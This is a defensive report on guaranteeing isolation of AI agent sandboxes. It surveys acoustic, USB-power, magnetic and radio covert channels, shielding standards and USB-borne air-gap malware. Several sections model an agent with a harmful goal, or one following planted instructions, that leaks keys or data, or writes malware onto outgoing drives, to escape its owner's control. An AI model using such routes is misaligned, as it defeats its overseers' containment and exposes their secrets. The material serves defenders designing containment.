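An "audio gap" thus guarantees only that no sound comes from the loudspeakers. Operators had relied on it to stop software from sending messages by sound, but the experiments show that software can still do so. Removing the loudspeakers still has some value, because they can produce clear sound at almost any pitch, including pitches that people can't hear, whereas a power supply can do so only in certain ranges that vary by model.

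### A result from 2026

Sound is only one way for data to leak. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, October 2026) showed that software could send data by controlling the power state of devices plugged into a computer's USB ports. The message isn't in the data that passes through the ports, so monitoring that data would not reveal it.

The program sent between 0.2 and 1 bit a second to a phone charging from the computer, somebody who could see an attached device, or a radio antenna touching the USB cable. It needed administrator rights, and its success also depended on the equipment. None of the five accessories the researchers tried worked as a signal on a desktop running Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and two of the five also failed on a Windows laptop. The researchers did not measure error rates systematically.

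Users may also notice the method, since devices may briefly stop working and the computer or phone may show notifications. Choi and colleagues suggest logging repeated changes to a device's power state, limiting unused ports and keeping personal phones away from sensitive computers. They have not tested these defences, and they point out that logs may be unreliable once hostile software has administrator rights.

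This last problem affects any defence that runs on the same computer as the agent. The owner could avoid it by putting a microphone or camera in the room and connecting it to a separate machine, but an attacker who got into that machine could use the microphone or camera as the receiver.

### Do these experiments matter for a sandbox?

All the covert-channel experiments start with hostile software already on the isolated computer. Keeping such software out is most of the job of defending a military or industrial network, and Choi and colleagues do not study how it got there. The experiments also need a receiver within range. In the Ben-Gurion scenarios this is usually an employee's or visitor's phone, which the attacker also has to infect. The researchers worked in laboratories, where they controlled both the computer and the receiver and could put the receiver wherever they liked.

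One can reasonably conclude that such attacks are impractical. An attacker who can infect both an isolated computer and a phone beside it may well have an easier way to get a password out. Kuhn wrote in 2006 that there were few published cases of anyone benefiting in practice even from reading unintended emissions. The known attacks on air-gapped networks, described in a later section, have used other routes.

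But this argument depends heavily on how hard it is to get hostile software onto the computer, and a sandbox's owner puts the agent there deliberately. If the agent is pursuing a harmful goal of its own, or following instructions an attacker planted in a file, the hostile software is already inside and can write any other programs it needs.

The agent may still lack the necessary privileges. Controlling the fans requires a suitable driver, and the USB method requires administrator rights on the real computer. An agent in a virtual machine normally deals with simulated devices and has neither. The power-supply method is harder to rule out, because Guri's program needed no special rights and a virtual machine does its calculations on the real processor. But Guri ran the program on ordinary Linux, so the results don't show how well it would work inside a virtual machine that shares its processor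 with others.

The need for a receiver is a stronger objection, and it applies to an agent as much as to any other software. An agent can't put a microphone in the room, and without an outside connection it can't infect somebody's phone, so it needs an accomplice who can do one or the other. The accomplice might be the attacker who planted the instructions. An agent acting alone would depend on somebody nearby who happened to be recording and knew what to look for. It also might never find out whether the message had arrived, because the receiver may have no way to reply, as in the SPECTER experiments.

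The laboratory conditions are less reassuring. The Signal Corps also thought it had a laboratory curiosity until Bell's engineers read its messages from across the street. The fan and disk experiments used an ordinary phone as the receiver, amid normal workplace noise. However, the published rates are mostly the best that researchers achieved with equipment they chose, while an agent has to use whatever computer it runs on.

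For most owners, the practical way to prevent these leaks is to control what is near the computer. A ban on phones would have to include watches, laptops and anything else with a microphone, and staff would have to enforce it. This is realistic in a locked server room but hardly in an open-plan office. The ban is necessary even when data leaks slowly, because a key or a single damaging fact takes very little time to send.

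An owner who can't control the room around the computer can still limit the information the agent has. If the sandbox contains only public code and invented test data, a channel that carries a few bits a second can leak little of value. This also protects against undiscovered channels, which no list of parts to remove can do.

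## How much do shielding, distance and noise guarantee?

An owner who can't stop a computer from giving off signals can still make them harder to receive. A metal wall or a longer distance weakens a signal, and a noise generator can drown it out. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed how to calculate the most information that can get through a noisy channel. For radio and similar channels, engineers use the Shannon–Hartley formula:

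C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the channel capacity in bits per second. B is the bandwidth, the width of the range of frequencies the sender uses, in hertz (cycles per second). S is the power of the signal at the receiver, and N is the power of the noise there. log₂ counts doublings, so log₂ 8 is 3. This simple form assumes random noise and the same signal-to-noise ratio across the whole frequency range.

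Bandwidth limits how many separate pulses a sender can transmit each second. The signal-to-noise ratio, S/N, limits how many pulse strengths the receiver can tell apart, and so how many bits each pulse can carry. A barrier lowers S and added noise raises N, so making the signal 100 times weaker reduces the capacity exactly as much as making the noise 100 times stronger.

Engineers give such ratios in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB is a factor of 10 in power, so 20 dB is a factor of 100 and 60 dB is a factor of a million. Decibels add, so a wall that weakens a signal by 40 dB and a noise source that raises the noise by 20 dB together lower the signal-to-noise ratio by 60 dB. Power is proportional to the square of field strength, so 20 dB is only a factor of 10 in field strength.

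The table applies the formula to a channel with a bandwidth of 10,000 hertz.

| Signal power compared with noise | S/N in decibels | Capacity in bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 times as strong | 60 | 199,000 |
| 10,000 times as strong | 40 | 133,000 |
| 100 times as strong | 20 | 66,600 |
| Equal | 0 | 10,000 |
| A hundredth as strong | −20 | 144 |
| A ten-thousandth as strong | −40 | 1.4 |

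A 20 dB barrier removes 99% of a signal's power. It removes only a third of the channel's capacity if the signal starts out very strong, but nearly 99% if the signal starts out no stronger than the noise. A modest shield around a strong source may therefore achieve very little until the owner adds more shielding or some noise. The capacity never reaches zero, which agrees with Lampson's remark that noise doesn't close a channel.

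### Why metal stops radio better than slow magnetic fields

A Faraday cage is a metal enclosure that blocks electromagnetic fields. A changing field drives electric currents in the metal, which create an opposing field. The slower the field changes, the weaker this effect is. A constant field drives no current, so a compass still works inside an ordinary cage.

The skin depth is the distance a field travels into a metal before its strength falls to about 37% of what it was at the surface. Each further skin depth weakens the field by the same proportion, or about 9 dB. For a good conductor, the skin depth δ is

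δ = √(ρ / (π f μ))

where ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f is the frequency and μ is the magnetic permeability, which measures how strongly the metal concentrates magnetic fields. If the frequency is 100 times lower, the skin depth is 10 times greater.

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) puts the skin depth of mild steel at 800 megahertz at roughly 7 micrometres. A 1-millimetre steel sheet is about 140 times as thick, so it should weaken the signal by more than 1,200 dB. No real room comes close, because nearly all the radio energy that escapes a steel room leaves through its openings. At 50 hertz the skin depth of copper is about 9 millimetres, so most of a field at that frequency passes through a thin copper sheet.

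One manufacturer's figures show the same difference. The datasheet for ETS-Lindgren's *Shielding Model Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure* (2026) lists an attenuation of 110 dB for radio waves between 30 megahertz and 1 gigahertz. For magnetic fields, the attenuation is 100 dB at 100 kilohertz, 56 dB at 14 kilohertz and only 20 dB at 1 kilohertz, the lowest frequency given. At 1 kilohertz, a tenth of the magnetic field's strength gets through, and a larger share would get through at lower frequencies.

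### ODINI

In *ODINI*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) used those lower frequencies to get a signal out of a Faraday cage. Their program varied a processor's workload, and the changing current produced a magnetic field that rose and fell fewer than 50 times a second. They calculated that a closed metal box with walls up to 3 millimetres thick would weaken such a field by at most 5 dB, leaving more than half its strength. They put a desktop computer in a Faraday cage, and a magnetic sensor a metre away detected the signal above the background noise.

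The often-quoted figure of 40 bits per second through a Faraday cage at 1.5 metres, which also appears in MIRI's study, combines the highest rate and the longest distance from different measurements. In the error tests, 40 bits per second worked without errors only within about 5 centimetres of the computer. At 20 centimetres, between a fifth and a third of the bits were wrong. At 1 metre, the usable rate was 1 bit per second, with up to 20% of the bits wrong, depending on the computer. The 1.5-metre figure comes from a server, which has more processor cores and gave a stronger signal at that distance. Guri and colleagues mention the cage only for the desktop at 1 metre, though by their calculation the metal would have made little difference to the other tests.

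The experiment reached only 1 bit per second, but it shows that "inside a Faraday cage" doesn't sufficiently describe a computer's protection. A useful description would specify how much the cage weakens signals and at which frequencies, such as "at least 100 dB from 100 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz". The owner would then know to look for other protection below 100 kilohertz.

The program needed no special privileges, and its signal was as strong from inside a virtual machine as from the real computer. This partly answers a question the power-supply experiment left open, but the test used a single desktop, so the result may not hold for a busy cloud server. Running other programs on the desktop weakened the signal only slightly.

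The low frequency that lets the field through metal also limits how much data it can carry, because the bandwidth B in the formula is at most 50 hertz. Guri and colleagues calculated capacities of 30 to 300 bits per second for desktops and servers, depending on the distance. These figures apply to the sensor they used, and a more sensitive one would raise the capacity because it would detect a weaker signal.

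An owner can block slow magnetic fields with mu-metal, an alloy that draws magnetic fields into itself. But a room lined with several layers of it is expensive and weighs several tons, and the lowest frequencies are still difficult to block. The owner can instead generate a magnetic field hundreds of times stronger than the processor's, or use special equipment to measure the processor's field and cancel it. Guri and colleagues also suggest running random calculations on the computer to disturb the signal, but this slows the computer down, and hostile software with enough privilege could stop it.

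### What distance adds

Distance is effective against slow magnetic fields. Away from a small source, the strength of such a field falls with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to an eighth, a reduction of 18 dB. In the ODINI measurements, one desktop's field was about 40 times weaker at 1 metre than at 20 centimetres, a reduction of 32 dB. Shielding of 3 millimetres of metal would have reduced it by 5 dB at most.

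Radio waves in open air weaken by only 6 dB each time the distance doubles, so the owner would have to keep receivers 1,000 times further away to weaken them by 60 dB with distance alone. The slow magnetic field weakens by the same amount at only 10 times the distance. It therefore makes sense to rely on metal against radio and on distance against slow magnetic fields.

A safe distance depends on how good the receiver is, and the owner seldom knows what a receiver outside the fence can do. Under the cube law, a spy would need a sensor about 1,000 times as sensitive to read a slow magnetic signal from 10 times as far away, and a place quiet enough to use it. For a radio signal, a receiver 10 times as sensitive would be enough, which is one reason to distrust rules like the American 200-foot zone of the 1950s. Distance also gives little protection against a signal that travels along a cable.

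### Two American standards

The NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), usually known as NSA 94-106, states how well a finished room must block signals. According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, rooms built to this standard are shielded on all six sides and can typically reduce signals by 100 dB at frequencies up to 10 gigahertz.

Testers put a transmitter on one side of the wall and a receiver on the other. They measure the walls, floor and ceiling, all around the door frame, and at the air ducts, filters and any joint they can reach. The lowest result counts as the attenuation of the room. This is the right way to score a shield, since a 100 dB wall is of little use around a 40 dB door. But the tests for magnetic fields start at 1 kilohertz, so a room could pass all of them and still let out a signal like ODINI's, which is at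 less than a twentieth of that frequency.

The other standard, Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), covers the rooms, known as SCIFs, in which American officials and contractors handle the most sensitive intelligence. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) set detailed rules for their walls, locks, alarms and soundproofing, but required radio shielding only if a specialist asked for it because signals would otherwise be too strong at the edge of the inspectable area around the room. A room deep inside a guarded site might therefore need no shielding.

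People in the building trade have confused the two standards, so In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* compares measurements from two rooms. One followed NSA 94-106. The other had ICD 705 walls plus several extras, including radio-shielded doors and electrical filters, but it also had windows. The NSA room blocked signals better by an average of at least 55 dB (a factor of about 300,000 in power) and by up to 80 dB. The comparison is a little unfair to the ICD 705 room, which only had to reach 10 to 30 dB and was measured at slightly different frequencies. On the other hand, that room was tested before the builders put up the last layer of plasterboard, and the screws for it would have made holes in the shielding foil.

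Those measurements predate a major 2025 update to ICD 705. In *Leasing SCIF Space*, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), lawyers who advise on SCIF leases, report that the update requires radio shielding in the walls, ceilings and doors, along with measures against TEMPEST leaks. They expect that many existing rooms, perhaps most, will need a complete rebuild. The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026), a guest article by a security manager at an aerospace company, says that all SCIFs in the United States must meet the directive by the end of 2028. Its claim that a properly built SCIF is "immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping techniques" is too strong for any room whose owner can't give a figure for its attenuation, and even a very good figure applies only to the frequencies tested.

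### Doors, cables and cooling

A sealed steel box would be an excellent shield, but a usable room needs openings for people, power and cooling. NAVFAC's *TEMPEST Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielded Enclosure* (2026), a model specification from the US Navy's construction command, shows how much work goes into those openings, even for a modest room that can be taken apart and moved.

The door needs at least one row of springy metal fingers around its edge to keep it in electrical contact with the frame. It also has to hang straight. In one test, the builders hang 46 kilograms of weights from the open door for ten minutes, and the gap may change by no more than 2 millimetres. Fitting a high-security lock to a radio-shielded door usually means taking it apart, which voids its security rating, according to In Compliance Magazine. The magazine knew of no door that met both the usual soundproofing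 requirements for a SCIF and the NSA's radio requirements, so builders install two doors, one behind the other.

Any wire that passes through the shield can pick up signals inside and carry them out, so every wire needs a filter, including data cables and the wires that control the heating. Some builders filter the power supply but not the data cables because these come up through the floor, but they can still carry signals out. Optical fibre is better because glass doesn't conduct electricity. It can pass through the wall in a narrow metal tube, which blocks radio waves whose wavelength is too long for the tube's width. NAVFAC wants such tubes to be at least five times as long as they are wide, and forbids running any metal through them, even the strengthening wires inside a fibre cable.

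Air vents use the same principle, with a metal honeycomb of many small tubes side by side. This works well for an office-sized load. Racks of AI hardware need far more air and power, and many more fibres, so MIRI expects reaching 100 dB around them to be complicated.

Ordinary building work can then undo much of the shielding. Hanging pipes and lights from a shielded ceiling can mean hundreds or thousands of holes, which a plumber is unlikely to know how to seal, so NAVFAC schedules the final test after all the pipes and cables are in. Software inside the room cannot change the metal, but even after the test, the guarantee holds only while the door is shut and its contacts are clean, and a person can easily prop the door open.

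### MIRI's proposal for data centres

MIRI's study covers a harder case than a sandbox. Countries might one day agree to limit AI and let inspectors monitor the data passing through the fibre cables of each other's data centres. An owner who wanted to cheat could send data some other way, perhaps using extra hardware hidden in the building. The study examines whether inspectors could make this too slow and risky to be worthwhile.

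The study accepts leaks of up to a few kilobits per second, because that rate is of almost no use for training or running a large AI model across several sites, and a stricter limit would cost far more. The table summarises the channels the study considers. Most of the rates come from experiments over short distances with purpose-built equipment.

| Channel | Rate that the study cites or estimates | Proposed defence |
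|---|---|---|
| Radio waves and light through air | 300 kilobits per second, from ordinary memory chips at very close range | Metal enclosure, radio noise, receivers that listen for signals |
| Optical fibre, including hidden fibre | Megabits per second (estimate) | Converting the light to electrical signals and back at the boundary, or inspection |
| Sound in air | 800 kilobits per second at 0.7 metres | Enclosure, bends in the air ducts, noise |
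| Vibration in solid objects | 17 megabits per second through 6 centimetres of steel | Air gaps between racks, vibration-absorbing mounts |
| Sound in cooling water | 4 megabits per second through layers of steel and water | Letting the water fall through air inside a tank |
| Electrical signals in power cables | Several megabits per second | Filters and added noise |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kilobits per second (estimate) | Connecting the water and pipes electrically to the enclosure |
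| People carrying devices in or out | No limit given | Guards, cameras and inspections |

The defences don't cover magnetic fields, heat or a few more exotic channels, because these are too slow to matter for this purpose. A leak like ODINI's would therefore stay open, and the inspectors would know about it.

To guard against radio transmissions, the inspectors would surround each group of eight racks with sheet metal and fill the inside with radio noise, which the metal keeps away from everyone else. The noise makes the attacker's signal harder to read, but the inspectors can still search for it. They could briefly switch the noise off at times the attacker can't predict and listen then. Or, because they generated the noise, they could subtract it from what their receiver picks up. Ordinary radio equipment has achieved a 39 dB reduction this way.

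By the Shannon–Hartley formula, limiting an attacker who can use a gigahertz of bandwidth to 1 kilobit per second means pushing the signal 62 dB below the noise, to less than a millionth of its power. Some existing enclosures weaken signals by 100 dB, so the target looks reachable with a cheaper, leakier enclosure plus added noise.

Power cables are more difficult because a filter that lets the mains current through also lets through other slow signals. Commercial filters typically leave a range of several kilohertz open. If that range is 10 kilohertz and the signal is between 1 and 100 times as strong as the noise, each cable can carry between 10,000 and 66,600 bits per second. A group of eight racks has 64 such cables, which can carry between 0.6 and 4.3 megabits per second in total. MIRI proposes adding noise to bring each cable down to tens of bits per second. Even at 20 bits per second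 each, 64 cables would carry almost 1.3 kilobits per second, a fair part of the allowance.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for each group of eight racks. At $4 million a rack, this is about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the hardware. The range is wide mainly because manufacturers now make most of the power filters by hand, and nobody knows what they would cost in large numbers. Guards and inspections are extra and could easily cost more than the parts. For example, taking apart ten racks to look for hidden devices could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment.

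The study took three weeks and relied on published work. Nobody has built a prototype, and MIRI suggests that the parties to an agreement would want to build one and try to defeat it before trusting the design. The study's conclusion that inspectors would have the advantage is therefore an informed expectation, and it also depends on guarded buildings and on an opponent who loses badly if caught cheating even once.

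#### How much of this applies to an AI agent?

An agent confined to software can use only the parts already in the machine. It can't lay a fibre or hide an ultrasonic transmitter in a rack, which rules out most of the fastest methods in the table. The main ones left are radio signals from standard components and signals in the power cables, which MIRI would deal with first anyway if time were short. MIRI cites an experiment in which ordinary memory chips sent 100 kilobits per second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall, so an owner can't rely on a thick wall as a shield. The owner of a sandbox also controls the building, and so can install an enclosure and power filters without having to treat the landlord as a possible adversary.

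In one respect, an agent is harder to guard against than a government policed by a treaty. A government that fears exposure may decide not to cheat, and inspectors who find a violation a week later have still done their job. If an agent sends out a secret key, finding the signal a week later doesn't make the key secret again. MIRI also draws this distinction, contrasting its problem with ordinary security, where one mistake may be enough for the defender to fail. MIRI's tolerance of a few kilobits per second therefore makes sense for policing a treaty, but an owner with secrets to keep can't simply adopt it.

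### What a few kilobits per second can carry

MIRI gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, which is 70 gigabytes, or 560 billion bits. Sending it at 5 kilobits per second takes about three and a half years. Sending a 256-bit encryption key at the same rate takes about a twentieth of a second. The table compares this rate with the 1 bit per second that ODINI achieved at a metre.

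| What leaks | Size in bits | Time at 5 kilobits per second | Time at 1 bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 | 0.0002 seconds | 1 second |
| An encryption key | 256 | 0.05 seconds | 4 minutes |
| A page of text (3,000 characters) | 24,000 | 5 seconds | 7 hours |
| A one-megabyte file | 8 million | 27 minutes | 3 months |
| The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model | 560 billion | 3.5 years | 18,000 years |

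A rate limit protects large files well, because copying a big model or a whole database takes so long that the owner has months or years to notice. But at 5 kilobits per second, a model a tenth as big would take only about four months, and a single day is enough to copy 54 megabytes, roughly a hundred novels in plain text. The length of a session matters as much as the rate, and ending the session after four hours would reduce this to 9 megabytes.

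The same limit barely protects a key or the result of a long calculation, which may be a single number. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* is a June 2026 paper on monitoring the data that enters and leaves AI clusters.

The paper calls trying to make even a single-bit leak impossible "likely futile". It says the remaining danger is secret computation inside the cluster, with only the small result sent out, and recommends separately checking what the processors are being used for.

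To protect a 256-bit key for a year by limiting the leak rate alone, an owner would have to keep the combined capacity of all channels below one bit every 34 hours. None of the shields or standards described here guarantees a limit anywhere near that low. Changing the key every hour would relax the limit to one bit every 14 seconds, but an old key that leaked later could still decrypt any data someone had recorded. It is easier to keep the key outside the sandbox, on a separate machine that performs every operation requiring it.

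## How have air gaps been crossed in practice?

The radio, sound and magnetic leaks described so far come from laboratory experiments. In real attacks, attackers have reached isolated computers using a USB drive that somebody carried across the gap.

People carry drives to and from isolated computers because the computers still need software updates and new data, and people want the results of their work. Japan's army keeps classified information on a closed network and brings in outside data on portable storage devices when necessary, according to Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan's Army* (2026). An air-gapped AI sandbox would likewise need task files and software packages brought in, and finished code and logs taken out. In Lampson's terms, the drive is a storage channel, and removing the network card doesn't close it.

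### ESET's 17 frameworks

In *Jumping the Air Gap*, the security company ESET (2021) compared all the malware frameworks then publicly known to target air-gapped networks. A framework is a set of malicious programs that work together. ESET counted 17, four of which had become public in the first half of 2020. It relied mainly on what more than ten organisations had published about them.

Air-gap malware had no agreed definition, so ESET chose its own. It counted only frameworks that gave the isolated computer and the attacker a hidden, offline way to communicate, either in both directions or only outwards from the computer. This excludes an ordinary virus that reaches an isolated computer by accident and sends nothing back.

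All 17 malware frameworks that ESET studied used USB drives to carry data across the gap. They all ran on Windows and spied on their targets. ESET found no case of actual or suspected transmission by radio, sound or any similar physical effect. Some people had claimed to see such transmission, but nobody had published a peer-reviewed analysis of a case.

The best-known of the 17 is Stuxnet, which destroyed centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to Urgent Communications' *USB devices the common denominator in all attacks on air-gapped systems*, operatives got a USB device carrying Stuxnet into a target computer, in an operation widely attributed to the United States and Israel. Stuxnet also collected information about engineering projects on the machines it infected, as SecurityWeek notes, so it fits ESET's description of espionage.

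Other frameworks reached military networks. Agent.btz infected a classified US military network, according to *Mind The Gap* (2024), an overview of air-gap security. Experts still disagree about who made it. The security company Trend Micro tracked a group called Tropic Trooper, which sought documents about defence and ships and whose USBferry malware had been active since 2014. The group knew that a military might check USB drives on a quarantined machine before letting them near an isolated network, so it looked for related organisations with weaker security. In one case it reached the military's isolated network through a military hospital.

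### Remote operators and people on site

ESET divides the frameworks by whether the attacker could work entirely remotely. It calls those that allowed this "connected" frameworks, and most were of this kind. The attacker first takes over an internet-connected computer in the target organisation, often by e-mail. When an employee plugs a USB drive into that computer, malware on the computer prepares the drive for the attack. The employee, unaware of this, later uses the drive on the isolated computer and brings it back with stolen data on it. The connected computer then sends the data to the attacker.

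The rarer "offline" frameworks use no internet-connected computer. Everything about these cases suggested to ESET that the attacker had somebody on site who prepared the drive, ran the malware on the isolated computer and took the data away.

About half of the 17 could only send data out, so their attackers had to decide in advance what the malware should look for and could not change that later. The other half could also receive commands, but most accepted only a few simple ones, such as copying files whose names matched a pattern.

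### Cases since 2021

In October 2024 ESET reported on GoldenJackal, a group that spies on governments and diplomats. The group had attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus, where ESET detected its tools in August and September 2019 and again in July 2021. From May 2022 to March 2024 it repeatedly attacked a national government organisation in a European Union country. In each place the group had a separate set of tools for reaching isolated computers by USB drive, and ESET thought it unusual for one group to build two such sets within five years.

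ESET first saw the newer tools in May 2022 but could not connect them to any known group. The attackers then used a program similar to one that another security company, Kaspersky, had already documented. ESET used that link to identify the group and traced its activity back to the embassy. It could not attribute the attacks to a particular country.

ESET did not find out how the attackers first got into either organisation. At the embassy, it found a program on a connected computer that took files off USB drives and sent them to the attackers, but it never found the program that must have put the files on the drives. Its account of how data left the isolated computers is therefore partly inferred, though the inference is fairly safe.

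In December 2025, researchers at the security company Zscaler discovered a more recent campaign, Ruby Jumper. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) attributes it with high confidence to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. Its tools use removable drives to pass commands to isolated computers and bring data back. Zscaler inferred from a decoy document, an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article, that the likely target was somebody interested in North Korean views of world events. Ruby Jumper is good evidence that a state-backed group was still developing tools to cross air gaps by USB drive in late 2025. It is weaker evidence of a successful crossing, because Park names no isolated network that the tools reached.

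A virus infection in Japan's army became public in June 2026. Newsweek, citing the newspaper Nikkei, reported that a soldier in Itami had complained of a slow computer in February 2025, and that a scan then found a virus from a USB drive. Six of eight drives carried the virus. More than 50 computers had been connected to the infected drives, and nearly half of those computers handled classified data.

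The army published its own findings in September, which 三村 (2026) summarises in *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明*. Personnel had brought in the drives against the rules, and the headquarters had then registered them as equipment during the response to an earthquake. Staff used them from April 2024, including on systems cut off from the internet, and had not run the virus scan that the rules required at every use. Investigators could not determine where the drives had come from.

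The defence ministry called the virus an old-fashioned one that only copies itself. The ministry found no stolen data, no outside communication and no spread to the systems the drives were connected to, and it has not confirmed the Chinese origin that Nikkei reported. By ESET's definition, the virus was not air-gap malware. But the drives were in use for about ten months before a slow computer led to its discovery.

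### What the record probably leaves out

Security companies find new malware largely through reports that their products send from customers' computers. Isolated computers send no such reports. ESET describes this as a significant blind spot and says that several of the frameworks were active for many years before anyone exposed them. For example, SecurityWeek reports that a sample of the USBStealer framework dates from 2005, but the first public description appeared in 2014.

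Three of the 17 frameworks are known only from Vault 7, a leak of CIA documents. The documents describe them as in use between 2013 and 2016, but ESET has never found a copy of any of them. It seems very likely that other frameworks exist that have been neither detected nor leaked.

The blind spot also affects which kinds of attack become known. A connected framework includes software on an ordinary computer, where a security product may detect it. An attack that sent data by radio to a receiver in a van might leave no trace on any computer that a security company monitors, which partly explains why no such cases are known.

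It is not entirely certain that all the frameworks used USB drives to carry information. ESET states in one part of its 2021 summary that all of them did, and in another that "practically all" did. When ESET reported on the Ramsay framework in 2020, it could not determine how the attackers retrieved data from isolated computers, according to an account on the security writer Schneier's blog.

None of this makes it likely that radio and sound attacks are common. A simpler explanation is that attackers didn't need them. A USB drive carries far more data in one trip than fan noise could in a lifetime. As long as people kept plugging in drives, attackers would have gained little from harder methods.

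ESET concludes that organisations should defend first against what known malware has done, and only then against techniques that nobody has been caught using. This is sound advice for most organisations. But attackers seem to have met few sites that actually blocked USB drives, so the record can't show what a determined attacker would do at one.

### What changes when an agent starts inside

An AI agent in an air-gapped sandbox starts inside the isolated network that these attackers were trying to reach, so defences that only keep malware out are of little use against it.

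An agent also needs fewer instructions. The outward-only frameworks could do only what they were programmed to do, because nobody could send them new commands once they were deployed. An agent can read the files it finds, decide which ones matter and change its approach if something fails.

However, the attackers had outside help that an agent acting alone lacks. In a connected framework, malware already on an ordinary computer read the drive and forwarded its contents, and in an offline framework a person did this. If an agent writes a secret to a drive and nobody outside knows to look for it, the secret probably goes no further than the drive's owner. An agent trying to get out, or to send a message to a stranger, would first have to get an outside computer to run something from the drive. By ESET's account, every known framework started outside and worked inwards, so none is a precedent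 for software that started on an isolated computer and got out without help.

The attackers needed a trick or an accomplice to get their programs to run on the far side of the gap. A coding agent often needs neither, because its finished work is a program that the owner means to run, quite possibly on a computer with internet access. If the agent is following instructions that an attacker planted, someone outside is already waiting for the results.

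The attackers also had more time than a sandboxed agent may have, which favours the sandbox's owner. GoldenJackal's attacks on the European organisation lasted almost two years, during which employees may have carried drives back and forth many times. An agent whose sandbox lasts an afternoon may see one drive leave, or none. A sandbox that runs for months and receives weekly updates is closer to the networks these groups attacked.

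The 17 frameworks can't tell us how likely an agent is to cross an air gap, because nobody knows how many attempts failed or how many networks were never attacked. All 17 ran on Windows, but this doesn't mean that a sandbox running Linux is safer, since spies write malware for the computers their targets use. The cases do show that malware can cross an air gap on removable media, and that people will carry infected drives across even when they know the rules.

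### Controlling the drives

ESET (2021) published a list of defences with its study. In September 2026, Japan's army announced two measures: a register of where each drive came from and a malware check every time a drive is used. The table lists both sets of defences and their main weaknesses.

| Measure | What it does | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or disable USB ports, except on computers that really need them | Leaves fewer places to plug in a drive | Software may be able to re-enable a port that was only disabled in software |
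| Check and clean every drive before it goes into an isolated computer | Catches known malware | New malware may pass, and busy staff may skip the check |
| Forbid computers to run programs from removable drives | Blocks several of the known techniques | It is a setting, which an administrator can change |
| Examine the isolated computers regularly | Makes up for the missing reports | It finds an intrusion only after it has happened |
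| Keep e-mail off the connected computers, or isolate it | Closes a common way into the outside half of the attack | Attackers have other ways in, such as infected drives |
| Record where each drive came from | Exposes drives with no known origin | It depends on honest and complete records |

ESET calls physically removing or disabling the USB ports on every isolated computer "the ultimate protection", but accepts that some organisations need them. Once the ports are removed, no USB drive can carry anything in or out until somebody opens the case and installs a new one.

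Where some ports have to stay, the usual compromise is a scanning station, a separate computer on which staff check each drive before taking it to the isolated network. Trend Micro mentions a quarantined machine like this. The station has to stay off the internet, because otherwise it could infect the drives it checks.

The Japanese case shows how such rules fail. The army already banned personal drives and required scanning, but staff brought in the drives anyway during an emergency. The drives then became official equipment, so nobody had much reason to question them. A physical limit would have worked better, such as blocking every computer port except one at the scanning station. On 2 July the government announced a survey of how local authorities throughout the country use USB drives, according to TechNews 科技新報's *隨身碟藏中國病毒，日本啟動全國自治體大調查* (2026).

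Most of this advice protects the isolated computer from the outside, but the owner of a sandbox has to worry at least as much about drives leaving it. Scanning is less effective on outgoing drives because scanners are best at recognising known malware, and an agent can write new malware. A safer rule is to treat every drive that has been in the sandbox as hostile. Staff can open it on a computer with no network connection, copy only the files they were expecting, and never plug the drive into anything else. Plain text results are easier to check than programs, and a log of what left and when at least lets the owner trace a leak later.

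Each trip with a drive is another chance to make a mistake, so fewer trips are safer. The owner needs only two if they load everything the agent needs before the session starts and collect the results once at the end. An owner who has to move files every day would probably do better to replace the drives with a one-way link, which physically carries signals in only one direction.

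## What can be guaranteed about the connections left open on purpose?

A sandbox with no openings would be fairly easy to guarantee but useless, because the agent has to receive a task, usually with some files, and somebody has to get the result. Most owners also let the agent install software packages, read web pages or call the company's other systems, so that it can do more useful work. Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that it would once have refused outright to give its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access was routine twelve months later.

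The connection between a sandbox and the model that controls it is easy to overlook. If the model runs outside the sandbox, as it often does, commands have to come in and output has to go back. Willison (2026), a programmer who has tested many sandboxes, released tools in November 2026 for this arrangement, which protects the agent's own machine from the code the agent runs. But a sandbox that takes commands from a model on the internet isn't air-gapped, even if its owner has removed every other connection. Removing that connection requires running the model on the isolated side.

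Hardware can guarantee which way information travels through each opening, and sometimes how much gets through, but it can do very little to control what that information contains.

### One-way links

An ordinary fibre-optic connection carries light both ways, often through two strands of glass, with a transmitter and a receiver at each end. A one-way link, or data diode, has a single strand with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Even an attacker who completely controls the receiving computer can't send anything back along the fibre, because that end has no transmitter. This is a physical guarantee as long as nobody adds a transmitter and no other cable joins the two computers.

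*Advanced Cryptographic Engineering*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's security textbook, mentions data diodes (one-way links) as a way to minimise the "trusted computing base", the parts of a system that must work correctly for it to be secure. A firewall that blocks outgoing traffic is a program, and a single flaw in it may let something out. The direction of data flow through a diode depends only on a light source and a light sensor.

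Guaranteeing that data can flow only one way makes ordinary file transfers harder. When a computer downloads a file, it normally confirms what has arrived so that the sender can resend whatever got lost. A one-way link can't carry that confirmation back, so the sender has to transmit everything several times or add enough extra data for the receiver to repair errors. Even then, the sender can't detect whether the file arrived.

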